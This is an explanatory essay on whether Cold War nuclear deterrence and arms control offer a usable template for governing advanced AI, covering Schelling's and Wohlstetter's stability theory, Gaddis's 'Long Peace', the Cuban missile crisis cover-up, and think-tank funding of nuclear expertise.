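# Is the Cold War a usable model for AI governance?

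## How nuclear stability was meant to work

Since 2023, statesmen, AI researchers and some historians have proposed governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) much as the United States and the Soviet Union governed nuclear weapons during the Cold War, their rivalry from the late 1940s to 1991. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that nuclear policy is mature enough to provide "a satisfactory template" for AI arms control. Whether the template fits depends first on what the nuclear system was and why its designers expected it to keep two heavily armed enemies from attacking each other.

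### From monopoly to the end of New START

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945, when it destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. It stayed well ahead after that, with 428 weapons to the Soviets' 25 in 1951 and 1,169 to 120 in 1953, according to Michael Gerson's chapter in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013). Officials in Washington were nervous despite this lead, less than a decade after Pearl Harbor. NSC-68, a 1950 policy paper, warned that two large arsenals might act "not as a deterrent, but as an incitement to war."

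The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, began threatening the Western position in Berlin in late 1958, and President Kennedy weighed military action there in the summer of 1961. In October 1962, the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union closer to nuclear war than they had ever been. In 1963 they set up the hotline, a direct link between Washington and Moscow. It was an early form of crisis management, the procedures and channels meant to keep a confrontation from becoming a war. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear states that joined promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

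The superpowers agreed to limit their own arsenals in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against incoming missiles, and an agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) capped the number of missile launchers. Neither required deep cuts. Those began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, and continued under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 and New START, signed in 2010.

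Little of this remains in force. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, and New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, so no treaty now limits American and Russian strategic forces. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American doubts about whether the US arsenal is large enough, given China's nuclear buildup. In May 2026 an NPT review conference ended without an agreed document, although its chair had cut the draft back to the treaty's most basic principles. Governments are investing in weapons and defences instead. The United States is pursuing a missile shield, the Golden Dome; France announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal; and China tested a missile over the Pacific in July. Perry World House doubts that anyone can adapt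 a model built by two superpowers to three nuclear peers. The treaty order lasted more than fifty years, so its collapse is poor evidence that it never worked, but the countries that built this proposed model for AI have mostly abandoned it.

### Why owning the bomb was not enough

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that would make it not worth doing. In the 1950s many Western commentators thought that nuclear weapons deterred attack more or less by existing. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had likened the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, and it seemed obvious to these commentators that neither would attack.

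The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and missiles to carry them, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, thought this complacent. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), which reached a wide public through the journal *Foreign Affairs* in 1959, he replied that the example works only if the ten bombs reach their targets. He reckoned that even if each bomber were at a separate base, in a shelter that could withstand almost anything short of a direct hit, its odds of surviving the attack aimed at it would be about one in a million. A country therefore deters an attack with the weapons it would have left afterwards. Strategists came to call this second-strike capability,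 meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still destroy the attacker.

Wohlstetter set out six hurdles for such a force. It must

- run for years in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents or false alarms;
- survive the enemy's attack;
- receive a decision to retaliate, over whatever communications still work;
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel for the mission;
- get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles;
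- destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

A retaliatory force that fails any one of these requirements fails altogether, and fixing one weakness often makes another worse. Submarines survive well, but a government may be unable to communicate with them after an attack, and their small missiles have little room for decoys. Building more bombers was not a solution either, because they cost far more than the missiles that could destroy them. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and an enemy missile costing sixteen million might destroy it. Allowing for misses, Wohlstetter estimated the attacker's cost advantage at ten to one or better.

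He also argued that a sane leader could start a nuclear war. Deterrence, he wrote, "is a matter of comparative risks." The Soviet Union had lost more than twenty million people in the Second World War and had recovered. Even if its leaders did not want war, they might sensibly decide that striking first was the smaller danger if they expected a disastrous defeat on their borders, a revolt spreading from Eastern Europe, or an American attack within hours.

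### The burglar downstairs

The economist Thomas Schelling took up that case. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Neither wants to shoot. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to, and so on. It seems that each side's small fear could increase the other's until somebody fires. Schelling wanted to know whether this could happen to people who reason correctly, a question he had already raised in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958).

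In Schelling's model, each side can attack or wait. Peace is worth 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. Schelling made up these numbers to illustrate the logic. Since peace is worth more to each side than a successful surprise attack, two sensible governments will both wait.

Now suppose there is a known chance, P, that the other side attacks even though it should not, through madness, mechanical failure or a mistake about what it really wants. Attacking first then yields 0.5 × (1 − P), because the surprise succeeds only if the other side has not attacked too. Waiting yields (1 − P) − 0.5P. If P is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so both sides hold their fire. If P is 0.8, waiting is worth −0.2 and attacking 0.1, so both shoot. Writing h for the value of a successful surprise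 attack, the general condition for waiting is

P < 1 − h

Schelling's result is less alarming than the story he began with, because the two sides' fears do not build on each other. Either the known chance of attack is enough on its own to justify shooting, or both sides can see that it isn't and have nothing further to fear.

The spiral returns if the two people are nervous. Each one's fear makes him more likely to fire, the other sees this, and the danger rises without either choosing to raise it. Schelling then showed that a calm government can behave the same way if it relies on an imperfect warning system. A radar operator may mistake bombers for seagulls or seagulls for bombers, and any rule that makes one mistake rarer makes the other more common. When an attack seems more likely, a prudent commander requires less evidence before launching, which raises the chance of launching on a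 false alarm. This puts the enemy in greater danger, so it also requires less evidence. Both sides may settle at a level of risk that neither wanted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each side's best individual choice leaves both worse off.

The two sides could agree to demand more evidence before launching, but neither could check that the other was keeping the agreement. The rule would apply only in an emergency, so cheating might not be discovered until it had started a war.

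Governments could at least see and change the weapons. The formula shows why this would help: if a surprise attack gains the attacker only 0.1 instead of 0.5, each side is better off waiting until the chance of being attacked reaches 90%. Schelling concluded that a government might even do well to reduce its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or to pay for a better warning system on the enemy's side. Similarly, a business partner might buy a padlock for a distrustful colleague who could not afford one, so that both would dare to use the same vault.

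### Counting what survives

In this body of theory, strategic stability means that neither side gains by striking first (crisis stability) or by building more weapons (arms-race stability). Gerson notes that writers of the late 1950s spoke simply of "stability" and mostly meant what people now call crisis stability. The historian Francis Gavin points out in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) that no agreed definition ever emerged, partly because the early strategists brought the word from different disciplines, as his colleague Benjamin Wilson has shown. Still, Schelling's own test is clear: a balance is stable when neither side, by striking first, can destroy the other's ability to strike back.

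A hypothetical example shows what the test involves. Two countries each have 100 missiles in silos that the enemy can find. Each missile carries one warhead, which has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at, independently of the others. If one country fires all its missiles, one at each enemy silo, it destroys 80 of the other country's missiles on average and leaves 20.

Next, the victim moves 50 of its missiles to submarines that nobody can find. The attacker can now aim two warheads at each of the remaining 50 silos. Each silo has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, chance of surviving both, so two missiles survive on land. With the 50 at sea, the victim has 52 left.

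In the final case, all the victim's missiles are back in silos and each of the attacker's missiles carries ten warheads. Twenty missiles carry 200 warheads, two for each of the 100 silos, and four of the victim's missiles survive.

| Illustrative case | Missiles the attacker fires | Missiles the victim has left | Missiles the attacker has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warhead each, all in silos | 100 | 20 | 0 |
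| Half the victim's missiles in submarines | 100 | 52 | 0 |
| Ten warheads on each attacking missile | 20 | 4 | 80 |

Whether 20 missiles are enough to deter depends on how much damage the attacker will accept. A leader who is sure that war is coming may prefer facing 20 to facing 100. If half the victim's force is at sea, he has much less reason to strike, since he would empty his own silos and still face more than half of what he feared. A government that knows its submarines will survive also need not launch on a doubtful radar signal, which removes the pressure behind Schelling's spiral of falling thresholds. For these reasons strategists called hidden forces "stabilising". Schelling thought Americans should not even want to be the only ones with invulnerable submarines, because an enemy who feels safe has less reason to shoot first. He expected the US Navy to keep looking for ways to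 detect submarines, but hoped it would fail.

Multiple warheads favor the attacker. In the third case, the attacker uses 20 missiles to destroy 96 and keeps 80, whose 800 warheads can threaten the victim's cities. The victim has about a 2% chance of losing every missile. If both countries have such missiles, each has an excellent first-strike capability and is also a valuable target, because one accurate warhead can destroy ten. Even if the two arsenals are equal, both governments would have reason to strike first in a crisis.

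In an arms race, large arsenals can be more stable than small ones, because a rival has to cheat or build on a huge scale to get ahead. Schelling supposed that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter, and that each enemy missile, with one warhead, has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country owns 200, the enemy needs just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it owns 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it owns 800, more than 2,400. Schelling warned that this calculation was much too simple to justify an arms race. The argument also fails once missiles carry many warheads. With ten on each, the enemy needs only 240 missiles to carry those 2,400 warheads, against the defender's 800. The country that is behind then has a strong reason to build more, which is what "destabilising" means in the long run.

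Defending cities against missiles was suspect for the same reason. A defence that would let many missiles through in a full attack might still stop the 20 or the four that survived a first strike, and so make striking first more attractive. In his foreword to Colby and Gerson, Schelling recalls the US defence secretary Robert McNamara persuading the Soviets of this, and the ABM Treaty followed. The logic is uncomfortable because it treats weapons that can kill only people as safe, and counterforce, the targeting of the enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities, as provocation. Schelling openly compared the balance of terror to an exchange of hostages in which each side leaves its hostages at home.

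### Arms control between enemies

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin turned this reasoning into a programme. Their definition treats arms control as an extension of military strategy. Michael Krepon's *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) reprints it as the most widely used definition. Enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, in holding down the costs and risks of the competition, and in limiting the violence if war comes anyway. Disarmament, the removal of the weapons, is a different aim and may conflict with arms control.

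Schelling had made the point a year earlier, in an essay for Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960). He argued that enemies might sensibly negotiate for fewer, more or different weapons, and that the result could cost more money than doing nothing. They did not have to trust each other, and he thought an agreement would be easier to reach if both sides openly admitted their distrust, as ancient despots did when they swapped hostages and drank from the same glass. Many of the measures needed no treaty. The United States kept some of its bombers in the air, gave up missiles that took longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, and put others in submarines and scattered concrete silos.

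All this protected the two homelands but did much less for West Berlin, which the United States had also promised to defend and could not hold with conventional troops. Few people would believe a threat to commit national suicide over one city. Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government could begin a limited war, or take some other risky action, that exposed both sides to a small and growing chance of disaster which neither fully controlled. Similarly, a man in a rowing boat who says he will drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows is not convincing, but he may be if he starts rocking the boat. In July 1961 Schelling advised Kennedy that the purpose of any nuclear use over Berlin should be to "pose a higher level of risk to the enemy", regardless of what it destroyed.

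Gavin sees a contradiction in Schelling's thinking that is hard to dismiss. As an arms controller, Schelling wanted to remove the danger of a war that nobody intended, but as a strategist he wanted to make use of that danger. A related worry is the stability–instability paradox, in which two sides that feel safe from all-out nuclear war may feel freer to fight at lower levels.

### What has to be true

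The theory rests on conditions that its authors sometimes stated and sometimes took for granted.

- There are few actors. Schelling's main model has two players, and he observed that a country which must also expect attack from elsewhere has less reason to relax its alert. Three nuclear peers raise the same difficulty, since a force big enough to survive an attack by two rivals together may look to either of them like a force for striking first.
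- The victim can tell who attacked. A threat of retaliation does not frighten someone who expects to stay anonymous. Schelling credits the Australian scholar Arthur Lee Burns with a nastier possibility, in which a third party starts a war between two others through an act of uncertain authorship.
- Each side can count the other's weapons. None of the sums above is possible otherwise. Under the INF Treaty, Fujimoto and Benz report, inspectors had to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside, and did it by measuring neutrons.
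- Retaliation is as good as certain. The force has to clear all of Wohlstetter's hurdles, and someone has to give the order when it can no longer save the country. The attacker must believe in advance that someone will.
- Leaders want to survive and want their countries to survive. In Schelling's model this is the assumption that peace is worth more than a successful surprise attack. Where it fails, h is greater than 1, no value of P satisfies the condition for waiting, and both sides attack. Madness and accident enter the model only through P, a number that it takes as given and does not explain.

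People disagree about how much this system can teach AI governance. Its admirers think it was managed well, and point to what the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the Long Peace, the absence of war between the great powers after 1945. Supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would apply deterrence directly to AI, with states threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain decisive AI superiority. Others would rather copy the treaties, inspections and hotlines. Many historians object that the Cold War was violent and militarised, and that it looks like a success only on a narrow view. Some of them argue that the doctrine of stability itself helped to drive the arms race. Researchers who study near misses, the accidents and false alarms that could have led to nuclear use, suspect that luck deserves much of the credit given to deterrence. Critics of the analogy think AI is too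 unlike a nuclear weapon for the lessons to transfer. Still others want the safeguards without the rivalry that produced them.

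## The claim that the Cold War was managed successfully, and how it spread

In 1986 John Lewis Gaddis published "The Long Peace" in the journal *International Security*. Cold War scholars still "endlessly debated" whether the United States or the Soviet Union bore primary responsibility for the hostility (Lebovic 2022, *Review Essay 447*). Gaddis asked why so much hostility had not led to a third world war.

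### Why the superpowers never fought

International Policy Digest quotes Gaddis's summary that the Cold War had produced "the longest period of stability in relations among the great powers" that the century had known. The settlement designed in Paris after the First World War was supposed to prevent another, but it lasted only twenty years. Nobody designed anything comparable after the Second World War. The victors quarrelled, divided Europe roughly where their armies had stopped, and built weapons that could destroy it, yet forty years later they had still not fought each other.

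Gaddis knew that "peace" was an odd word for the years of the Korean and Vietnam wars. In a passage that E-International Relations reproduces, he listed "a whole series of protracted and devastating limited wars" and asked whether he was stretching the term. He used it to mean stable relations between the great powers, not a world free of violence.

Part of his explanation was that there were only two superpowers. This arrangement matched the real distribution of power after 1945, and it was simple enough to survive mediocre leaders, whereas the European balance of the nineteenth century had needed a statesman as skilled as Bismarck. It could also survive defections, and the balance between the superpowers barely changed when China broke with Moscow and when France left NATO's military command. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz had already built a general theory on this idea in 1979,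 although the Cold War is almost the only case that supports it.

Nuclear weapons made both governments cautious, because neither could imagine a short and victorious war as European leaders had in 1914. Satellites helped too. From the early 1960s each side could photograph and count the other's missiles, which made a surprise attack harder to prepare and a treaty easier to check. Both governments also came to care more about surviving than about converting the world to their beliefs. Finally, Gaddis thought that they had worked out a set of rules which neither ever wrote down:

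- respect the other side's sphere of influence;
- avoid direct combat between American and Soviet forces;
- treat nuclear weapons as a last resort;
- put up with strange arrangements that everyone understands, such as a divided Berlin, if the alternative is unpredictable;
- do not try to undermine the other side's leaders.

When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian revolution in 1956, for example, the United States protested and stayed out.

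The article credits the peace mostly to circumstances and to habits that the two governments picked up along the way, and very little of this amounts to management. Gaddis wrote, in a line quoted by History News Network, that the postwar nations had "lucked into a system of international relations" that kept order better than anyone had a right to expect. People who cite the Long Peace as proof of skilful statecraft are adding a claim of their own. The difference matters because governments can copy a hotline or an inspection regime, but they can't arrange for a new technology to have only two serious owners.

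### From keeping the peace to winning

Gaddis later judged the outcome more favourably, though he also acknowledged a drawback that the 1986 article had not stressed. In *The New Cold War History*, Gaddis (1998) told an audience of schoolteachers that nuclear weapons had stabilised the conflict but had probably prolonged it. By the early 1960s capitalism had revived, the communist economies were not catching up, and Moscow had fallen out with Beijing. Gaddis argued that the Cold War did not end then because people had begun to measure power almost entirely in warheads, and by that measure the Soviet Union looked healthy until it collapsed.

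In *The Cold War*, a short history for readers too young to remember the conflict, Gaddis (2005) called it "a necessary contest that settled fundamental issues once and for all." He was "quite sure" that the world was better because the conflict was fought the way it was and won by the side that won it.

Gaddis gives a more compact account of why no great war came than he did in 1986. He argues that memories of the Second World War can't be the reason, because memories of the First didn't prevent the Second. Robert Oppenheimer predicted in 1946 that any new major war would be atomic. Gaddis thinks Oppenheimer's logic was right but that the Cold War reversed it: because a great war would be atomic, nobody started one. Leaders were probably as belligerent as their predecessors, but they had lost the optimism that makes belligerent people go to war. Conquering territory also became less useful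 once missiles could reach any territory within minutes, and satellites made it impossible to hide an army. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 surprised the world only because analysts misread what they could see.

The book then adds two achievements unrelated to arms control. Dictatorship lost its prestige, and by one count the number of democracies quintupled in the second half of the century. Gaddis weighs these against the risks that governments ran with everyone's future, the money they spent on useless weapons, the damage to health and the environment, the repression and the deaths. He concludes that the Cold War "could have been worse—much worse."

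That is true, but it is an easy standard to meet. Almost any other course of events looks like a success compared with a nuclear war or a worldwide tyranny. Gaddis does not compare the Cold War with one in which the same two powers built fewer weapons, intervened less often, and still avoided a great war. A reader deciding whether to repeat the policy needs that comparison too.

Hal Brands, a historian at Johns Hopkins University and a former Pentagon adviser, drew practical lessons from the Cold War in *The Twilight Struggle* (2022). Its chapters, as listed by ECU Libraries, include "Forging a strategy" and "Managing the endgame", and the book ends with twelve lessons. Brands wants Americans to recover the "muscle memory" of containment, the policy of holding back Soviet power until it decayed. Jacobin's *The Last Cold War Was Disastrous*, a hostile review, reports that containment cost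 5 to 10 percent of national income and that Brands asks Americans to accept "the need to see competition as a way of life."

There is a good argument that the Cold War was managed successfully. The United States had to compete with the Soviet Union for four decades without fighting it or giving in, and it did. Any country in a long rivalry has to keep costs bearable, hold allies together, judge what the enemy wants and decide which places are not worth contesting. The Cold War is the best-documented example of a government trying to do all of this under a nuclear threat. According to the United States Studies Centre's *What can the Cold War teach us about strategic competition*, Brands thinks the lessons hold whether or not the rivalries with China and Russia count as a new Cold War.

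Still, Gaddis in 1986 was praising the way two rivals avoided war with each other, while Brands is praising the way one of them won. A government that wants to slow an AI race and one that wants to win it can therefore both cite the Cold War as their model.

### A successful regime that AI may not be able to copy

Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and documentary film-maker (not the historian Niall Ferguson, discussed below), applied the success story to AI in June 2026. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson 2026) describes the nuclear order as an elaborate system under American leadership. It included NATO and the promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons, early-warning systems, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet-American treaties and their inspections, export controls on missile technology, and many people paid to think about strategy. Ferguson calls the system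 "remarkably successful" because few countries acquired the bomb, nuclear powers did not go to war with each other directly, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

The second count is a little generous. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kargil in 1999, when both had nuclear weapons. Neither conflict became a full-scale war, so a weaker version of the claim still holds.

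Ferguson does not conclude that governments should build the same thing for AI. The ingredients of AI weapons, which he lists as drone designs, explosives, graphics chips and openly published models, are already widespread and fairly easy to hide. He thinks reliable verification of an AI treaty is "nearly impossible", because a government can conceal or falsify software and training data. Inspectors would also be well placed to spy, since a country that opened its most advanced systems to a rival would be showing it how to attack them. He therefore rejects several proposals whose aims he admires, including an American offer to relax export controls in return for a safety treaty with China, a ban on lethal AI drones modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a pause in AI development. He expects the United States and China to cooperate on a few narrow matters, such as keeping AI models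 from starting a war by accident or helping terrorists. Otherwise he wants the United States and Europe to rebuild their armed forces around drones and AI.

Ferguson's position shows that someone can admire the nuclear regime without wanting to copy it. It also fits Gaddis's explanation uncomfortably well, because satellites made the Cold War rivals visible to each other and Ferguson believes that nothing does the same for software. He offers little argument for this, and his essay does not discuss researchers' proposals to check AI agreements by monitoring chips and data centres, which are much easier to find than code. Ferguson discloses that he is a limited partner in six AI venture funds and holds shares in Nvidia and many AI start-ups. These investments don't make his case against limits on AI wrong, but they are a reason to read it with care.

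### How people learned the story of October 1962

People in foreign policy circles now accept a judgement like "remarkably successful" with little argument. Part of the reason is the story of the Cuban missile crisis, the best-known account of how leaders handled the nuclear danger.

A trade settled the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* recounts that on the evening of October 27, 1962, President Kennedy sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin agreed that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, provided that Moscow kept the deal secret. The public heard a different version, in which the president found Soviet missiles in Cuba, chose a naval blockade over an air strike, held firm, and left Khrushchev a way out. In that version, Khrushchev withdrew the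 missiles in return for a loose promise that the United States would not invade Cuba.

Khrushchev tried to confirm the bargain in a private letter the next day, but the Kennedys decided to leave no paper trail. *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*, from the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, describes how President Kennedy then misled his three living predecessors. He told Dwight Eisenhower that "we couldn't get into that" deal, Harry Truman that he had rejected it, and Herbert Hoover that the Soviets had returned to a more reasonable position. An article in the *Saturday Evening Post* gave the public a similar account. The historian Sheldon Stern says the article "squared perfectly with the emerging administration cover story" (quoted in National Security Archive, 2022).

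The US government had to remove the missiles without anyone connecting the two withdrawals. It told its embassies in Ankara and Rome to avoid "fallacious comparison" between them and not to help photographers, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. Italy also had Jupiters, and "almost everyone" in its leadership still believed there had been a deal, according to a report by Henry Kissinger that Burr and Nuti cite in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

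Khrushchev stated plainly in his posthumous 1974 memoirs that there had been an agreement, as the National Security Archive notes, and many scholars came to suspect it. Senior Kennedy officials did not fully acknowledge the agreement until 1989, when Dobrynin described the meeting. That same year Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, admitted that he had cut the explicit bargain from *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, when he edited it for publication. As late as September 2013, the Defense Department released a document in which it had blacked out references to Turkey in a passage about a message that Khrushchev had broadcast to the world. The National Security Archive (2014) called this decision "inane".

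For twenty-seven years, officials and students learned from an account that left out the president's pledge to remove the Jupiter missiles in return for the Soviet retreat. They could therefore reasonably conclude that an adversary backs down when a president is firm and precise. The concession was perhaps small. Khrushchev himself called it symbolic, because the Jupiters were already obsolete.

Admirers of Kennedy can answer that the true story shows better crisis management than the false one, because he found terms that his opponent would accept and kept them from wrecking his alliances. This is a fair reply, and it supports the claim that restraint and private communication helped to prevent a war, but not the lesson about firmness that people had been taking from the case. It also doesn't account for events that neither leader controlled. On the same day, for example, American ships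 were harassing a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo.

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) made the crisis a standard case in the teaching of government. Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, explained the thirteen days in three ways. The first explanation treats each government as a single rational actor. The second looks at the routines of large organisations. It can explain, for instance, why Soviet crews in Cuba laid out missile sites in the same pattern they used at home, which American analysts had already learned to recognise. The third treats decisions as the result of bargaining among officials who want different things.

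Read closely, the book undermines the idea that leaders calmly controlled the crisis, since two of its three models describe governments doing things that no leader intended. But it also taught generations of students to look to October 1962 for lessons about nuclear danger, and most of them would remember that the crisis ended well. Scholars were also building theories on very little evidence. The National Security Archive (2024) complains that "political science models rushed in where angels feared to tread" while the documents stayed closed.

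### Victory in 1991

*The Long Peace, by John Lewis Gaddis*, a review of Gaddis's essays, points out that much of the American foreign policy establishment had accepted the idea of a managed rivalry a decade before he named the Long Peace. The idea was the rationale for détente, the attempt in the 1970s to relax tensions and follow agreed rules. It was still disputed in the early 1980s, when many conservatives thought that stability meant accepting Soviet power forever.

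The Soviet collapse in 1991 allowed both sides of the dispute to call the Cold War a success without agreeing on why. People who had favoured stability could point out that there had been no great war, and people who had favoured confrontation could point out that the United States had won.

Critics used the word "triumphalism" for the belief that the outcome of the Cold War had vindicated American policy as a whole. *Cold War Triumphalism: The Misuse of History After the Fall of Communism* (2004), a collection of essays edited by the historian Ellen Schrecker, argued that the victory story left out the harm the conflict had done at home and abroad, and that politicians were using the story to justify new uses of American power. The book came out the year after the United States invaded Iraq.

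Two years later Tony Judt, a historian of Europe, made a similar case against Gaddis in The New York Review of Books. He called Gaddis "an unapologetic triumphalist" who had written a history of America's cold war, told in the way most agreeable to Americans. Judt's most useful point is that Gaddis mentions the American-backed coups in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and remarks that the consequences "proved costly", but leaves those consequences out of his judgement of the Cold War as a whole. Judt also noticed that the index has no entry for Argentina, Brazil, the Congo or Indonesia. Omissions like these can produce a favourable judgement even if every sentence in the book is accurate.

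The story persisted despite its critics, and Gaddis reached an unusually wide audience. He lectured twice a week each autumn to several hundred Yale undergraduates, and wrote the 2005 book partly because they wanted more years covered in fewer words. More than forty teachers from seventeen American states and two other countries attended the 1998 lecture and could use it in their own classrooms. President George W. Bush gave him the National Humanities Medal in 2005, and the book won a prize named after Truman in 2006, according to a Czech review, *John Lewis Gaddis, The Cold War*. The Independent called the book "an insider's textbook" and suggested that it might represent "the post-Cold War consensus".

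By 2018 writers on foreign policy took it for granted that the Long Peace was a great success and argued about what had caused it. Allison complained in Foreign Affairs of a "reigning consensus" that the main cause was the liberal international order, the network of alliances and institutions under American leadership. He thought, much as Gaddis had in 1986, that the peace was an unintended result of the superpowers' struggle.

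### Historians for the White House

The story also reached government through universities. In 2000 Gaddis helped to found a course in grand strategy at Yale, with the historian Paul Kennedy and the former diplomat Charles Hill. They wanted to teach future leaders grand strategy, which means matching all of a country's resources to its largest aims. Other universities started similar programmes. Wealthy donors endowed the Yale course, and its director, the historian Beverly Gage, resigned in 2021, saying that the university had not protected it from the donors' influence.

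In 2016, Allison and the historian Niall Ferguson wrote a manifesto for the wider movement. The Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto* says that applied historians "begin with a current choice or predicament" and search the past for precedents. Allison and Ferguson proposed a White House Council of Historical Advisers, modelled on the president's Council of Economic Advisers, to answer questions about the present, such as whether anything like the jihadist group ISIS had existed before. Their best example was the financial crisis of 2008, when the head of the US central bank happened to be a scholar of the Great Depression and acted quickly to avoid repeating its mistakes.

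The manifesto gives the Cold War a privileged place. It calls Kissinger the most consequential modern practitioner of applied history. To show how a president might learn from a predecessor, it compares Kennedy's secret bargain in 1962 with Barack Obama's nuclear agreement with Iran. It suggests that there was room for an "ugly deal" between surrender and war. The case was still taught after the missile trade was disclosed, but Kennedy was now presented as a model of flexibility rather than resolve.

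Allison and Ferguson knew that analogies mislead. They recommend a test from the historian Ernest May, who told policymakers to write the analogy at the top of a page, list similarities in one column and differences in another, and consult a historian if they could not find three of each. This is sensible advice, but the test is easy to pass because almost any two rivalries share three features and differ in three. It also does not show which difference would make the borrowed policy fail, which is usually what a government most needs to know.

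Some critics thought the project too close to power. Reason's *The Executive Branch Doesn't Need a New Ornament* called the proposed advisers "court historians". A writer for History News Network asked, "Is it the state that needs the historian, or the historian the state?" A scholar who hopes to advise presidents has some reason to find usable lessons in the past rather than conclude that leaders were lucky, because luck gives a national security adviser little to act on.

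No president has created the council, but people in the movement have still had access to government. Brands, who holds a chair named after Kissinger, joined a State Department advisory board under President Biden. Harvard's Applied History Project hosted him in conversation with Allison, according to the Belfer Center, and Open Road Media's publicity for his book includes praise from Stephen Hadley, George W. Bush's national security adviser. Kissinger and Allison later applied Cold War precedents to AI, and Niall Ferguson did so separately.

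These connections show that influential people spread the success story, but not that everyone in the movement believed the same thing. Francis Gavin, who doubts that strategic stability ever had a clear meaning, is also a leading advocate of using history in policymaking. War on the Rocks quotes his view that history teaches "humility and prudence".

### Who pays for nuclear expertise

Funding may also have narrowed the range of opinion. At the end of 2022, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, then both at Sciences Po in Paris, published a study of think-tank funding. They started from a suggestion by the scholars Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka that institutions supporting the existing nuclear order receive money, political backing and a reputation for relevance, while those that question it do not.

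In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas summarise their study of funding at 45 of the world's top-ranked think tanks in foreign affairs and national security. They looked for money from companies that make nuclear weapons or their parts, and from governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence. All 45 institutions acknowledged funding from at least one of these sources. Funding from donors who want to abolish nuclear weapons was tiny by comparison.

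They also interviewed analysts and the people who hand out grants, and found three ways in which the money might matter.

- Censorship was rare. One analyst described a project that ended after a major funder intervened.
- Self-censorship was common. Most of the analysts admitted to it, and some feared that bold proposals, especially for disarmament, would scare off funders.
- Selection mattered most. Donors seldom dictate what an analyst writes, but they choose which institutes and questions get money, so people with unwelcome views may never be in a position to write anything.

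A grant manager at a company involved in nuclear weapons said that it paid to improve its "brand" and hoped recipients would think twice before harming its interests. If the company had wanted solid analysis, the manager said, it would have gone elsewhere. Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) adds that an institute went bankrupt when a country under American nuclear protection suddenly withdrew its support. A former employee was certain that the motive was political, because the institute had been questioning nuclear deterrence. Responsible Statecraft has its own political aims, since it belongs to the Quincy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for a less military American foreign policy.

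The study is good evidence that the funding is widespread and that some analysts adjust to it, but weaker evidence that it changed what the field as a whole believes. All 45 institutions took such funding, so there was no unfunded group to compare them with. Most did not disclose how much they received, and for some it was a small part of the budget. The interviews include only people who agreed to talk. The direction of influence is also uncertain, since a defence ministry may fund analysts who already agree with it. Egeland and Pelopidas accept most of these limits. They say they value the work of many of the think tanks and are worried about the make-up of the whole community, not the honesty of particular experts. In an earlier survey of the same kind of funding, Responsible Statecraft (2021) conceded that nobody yet knew how the donations had influenced the recipients' work.

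Egeland and Pelopidas asked about nuclear policy in general, not the history of the Cold War, and nobody has shown that donors paid for a favourable account of the years from 1945 to 1991. It is still reasonable to infer that funding encouraged such an account, because an analyst whose institute depends on grants from governments that rely on deterrence has little to gain by questioning whether deterrence worked.

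### Whether a popular belief is also true

How the belief spread does not show that it is false. A drug may work even if the company that makes it paid for the trial. Kennedy's officials lied about how the missile crisis ended, but it did end without a war.

The history of the belief affects how much weight expert agreement deserves. Agreement among 45 institutes would be impressive if they had reached the same view of deterrence independently, but it counts for much less if they share donors and their staff read the same textbooks and hope for the same government jobs. An outsider who hears that nearly every expert thinks the Cold War was well managed should therefore ask for the evidence.

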